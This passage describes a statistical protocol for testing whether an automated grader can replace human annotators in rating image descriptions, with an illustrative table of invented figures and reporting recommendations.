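The main test is a paired bootstrap of the difference in ρ. For each criterion, the researchers draw 400 answers with replacement and compute six correlations on that draw, three between annotators and three between the grader and an annotator. They subtract the human average from the grader's average and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval, and the grader passes if the interval's lower end is above −0.07. If a wrong pass on any one criterion would be a serious problem, 98.3% intervals keep the combined risk of a wrong pass at the level of a single test.

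Two further checks use the same images. The first compares average scores and histograms, and researchers can also run AltRA-Test on the same ratings. In the second, the grader scores everything again without the images, and the researchers recompute its ρ with the annotators. The table shows possible results, with invented figures for the grader.

| Result | Coherence | Helpfulness | Reference |
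|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human ρ | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Grader-human ρ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.01 to 0.09 | −0.08 to 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Grader's average score minus annotators' | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Grader-human ρ without the images | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

This grader could replace an annotator on coherence. It fails on helpfulness, but the interval includes zero, so it may be as good as a person, and a new, larger sample could settle the question. It passes the main test on reference but still shouldn't replace an annotator there. Its scores are almost two points too high, which a correction could fix, but it also does nearly as well without the images, so it would probably miss a sentence that describes the wrong picture.

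Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting who the annotators were, how they were trained, how much they agreed and why the researchers chose the margin. For this protocol, the report should also include the correlation with each annotator, the average scores, the exact model and prompt, and the number of graders and prompts the researchers tried. If others later test twenty new models on the same 400 images, the top one will probably have benefited from some luck, so it needs to be tested on a fresh sample before it replaces an annotator.
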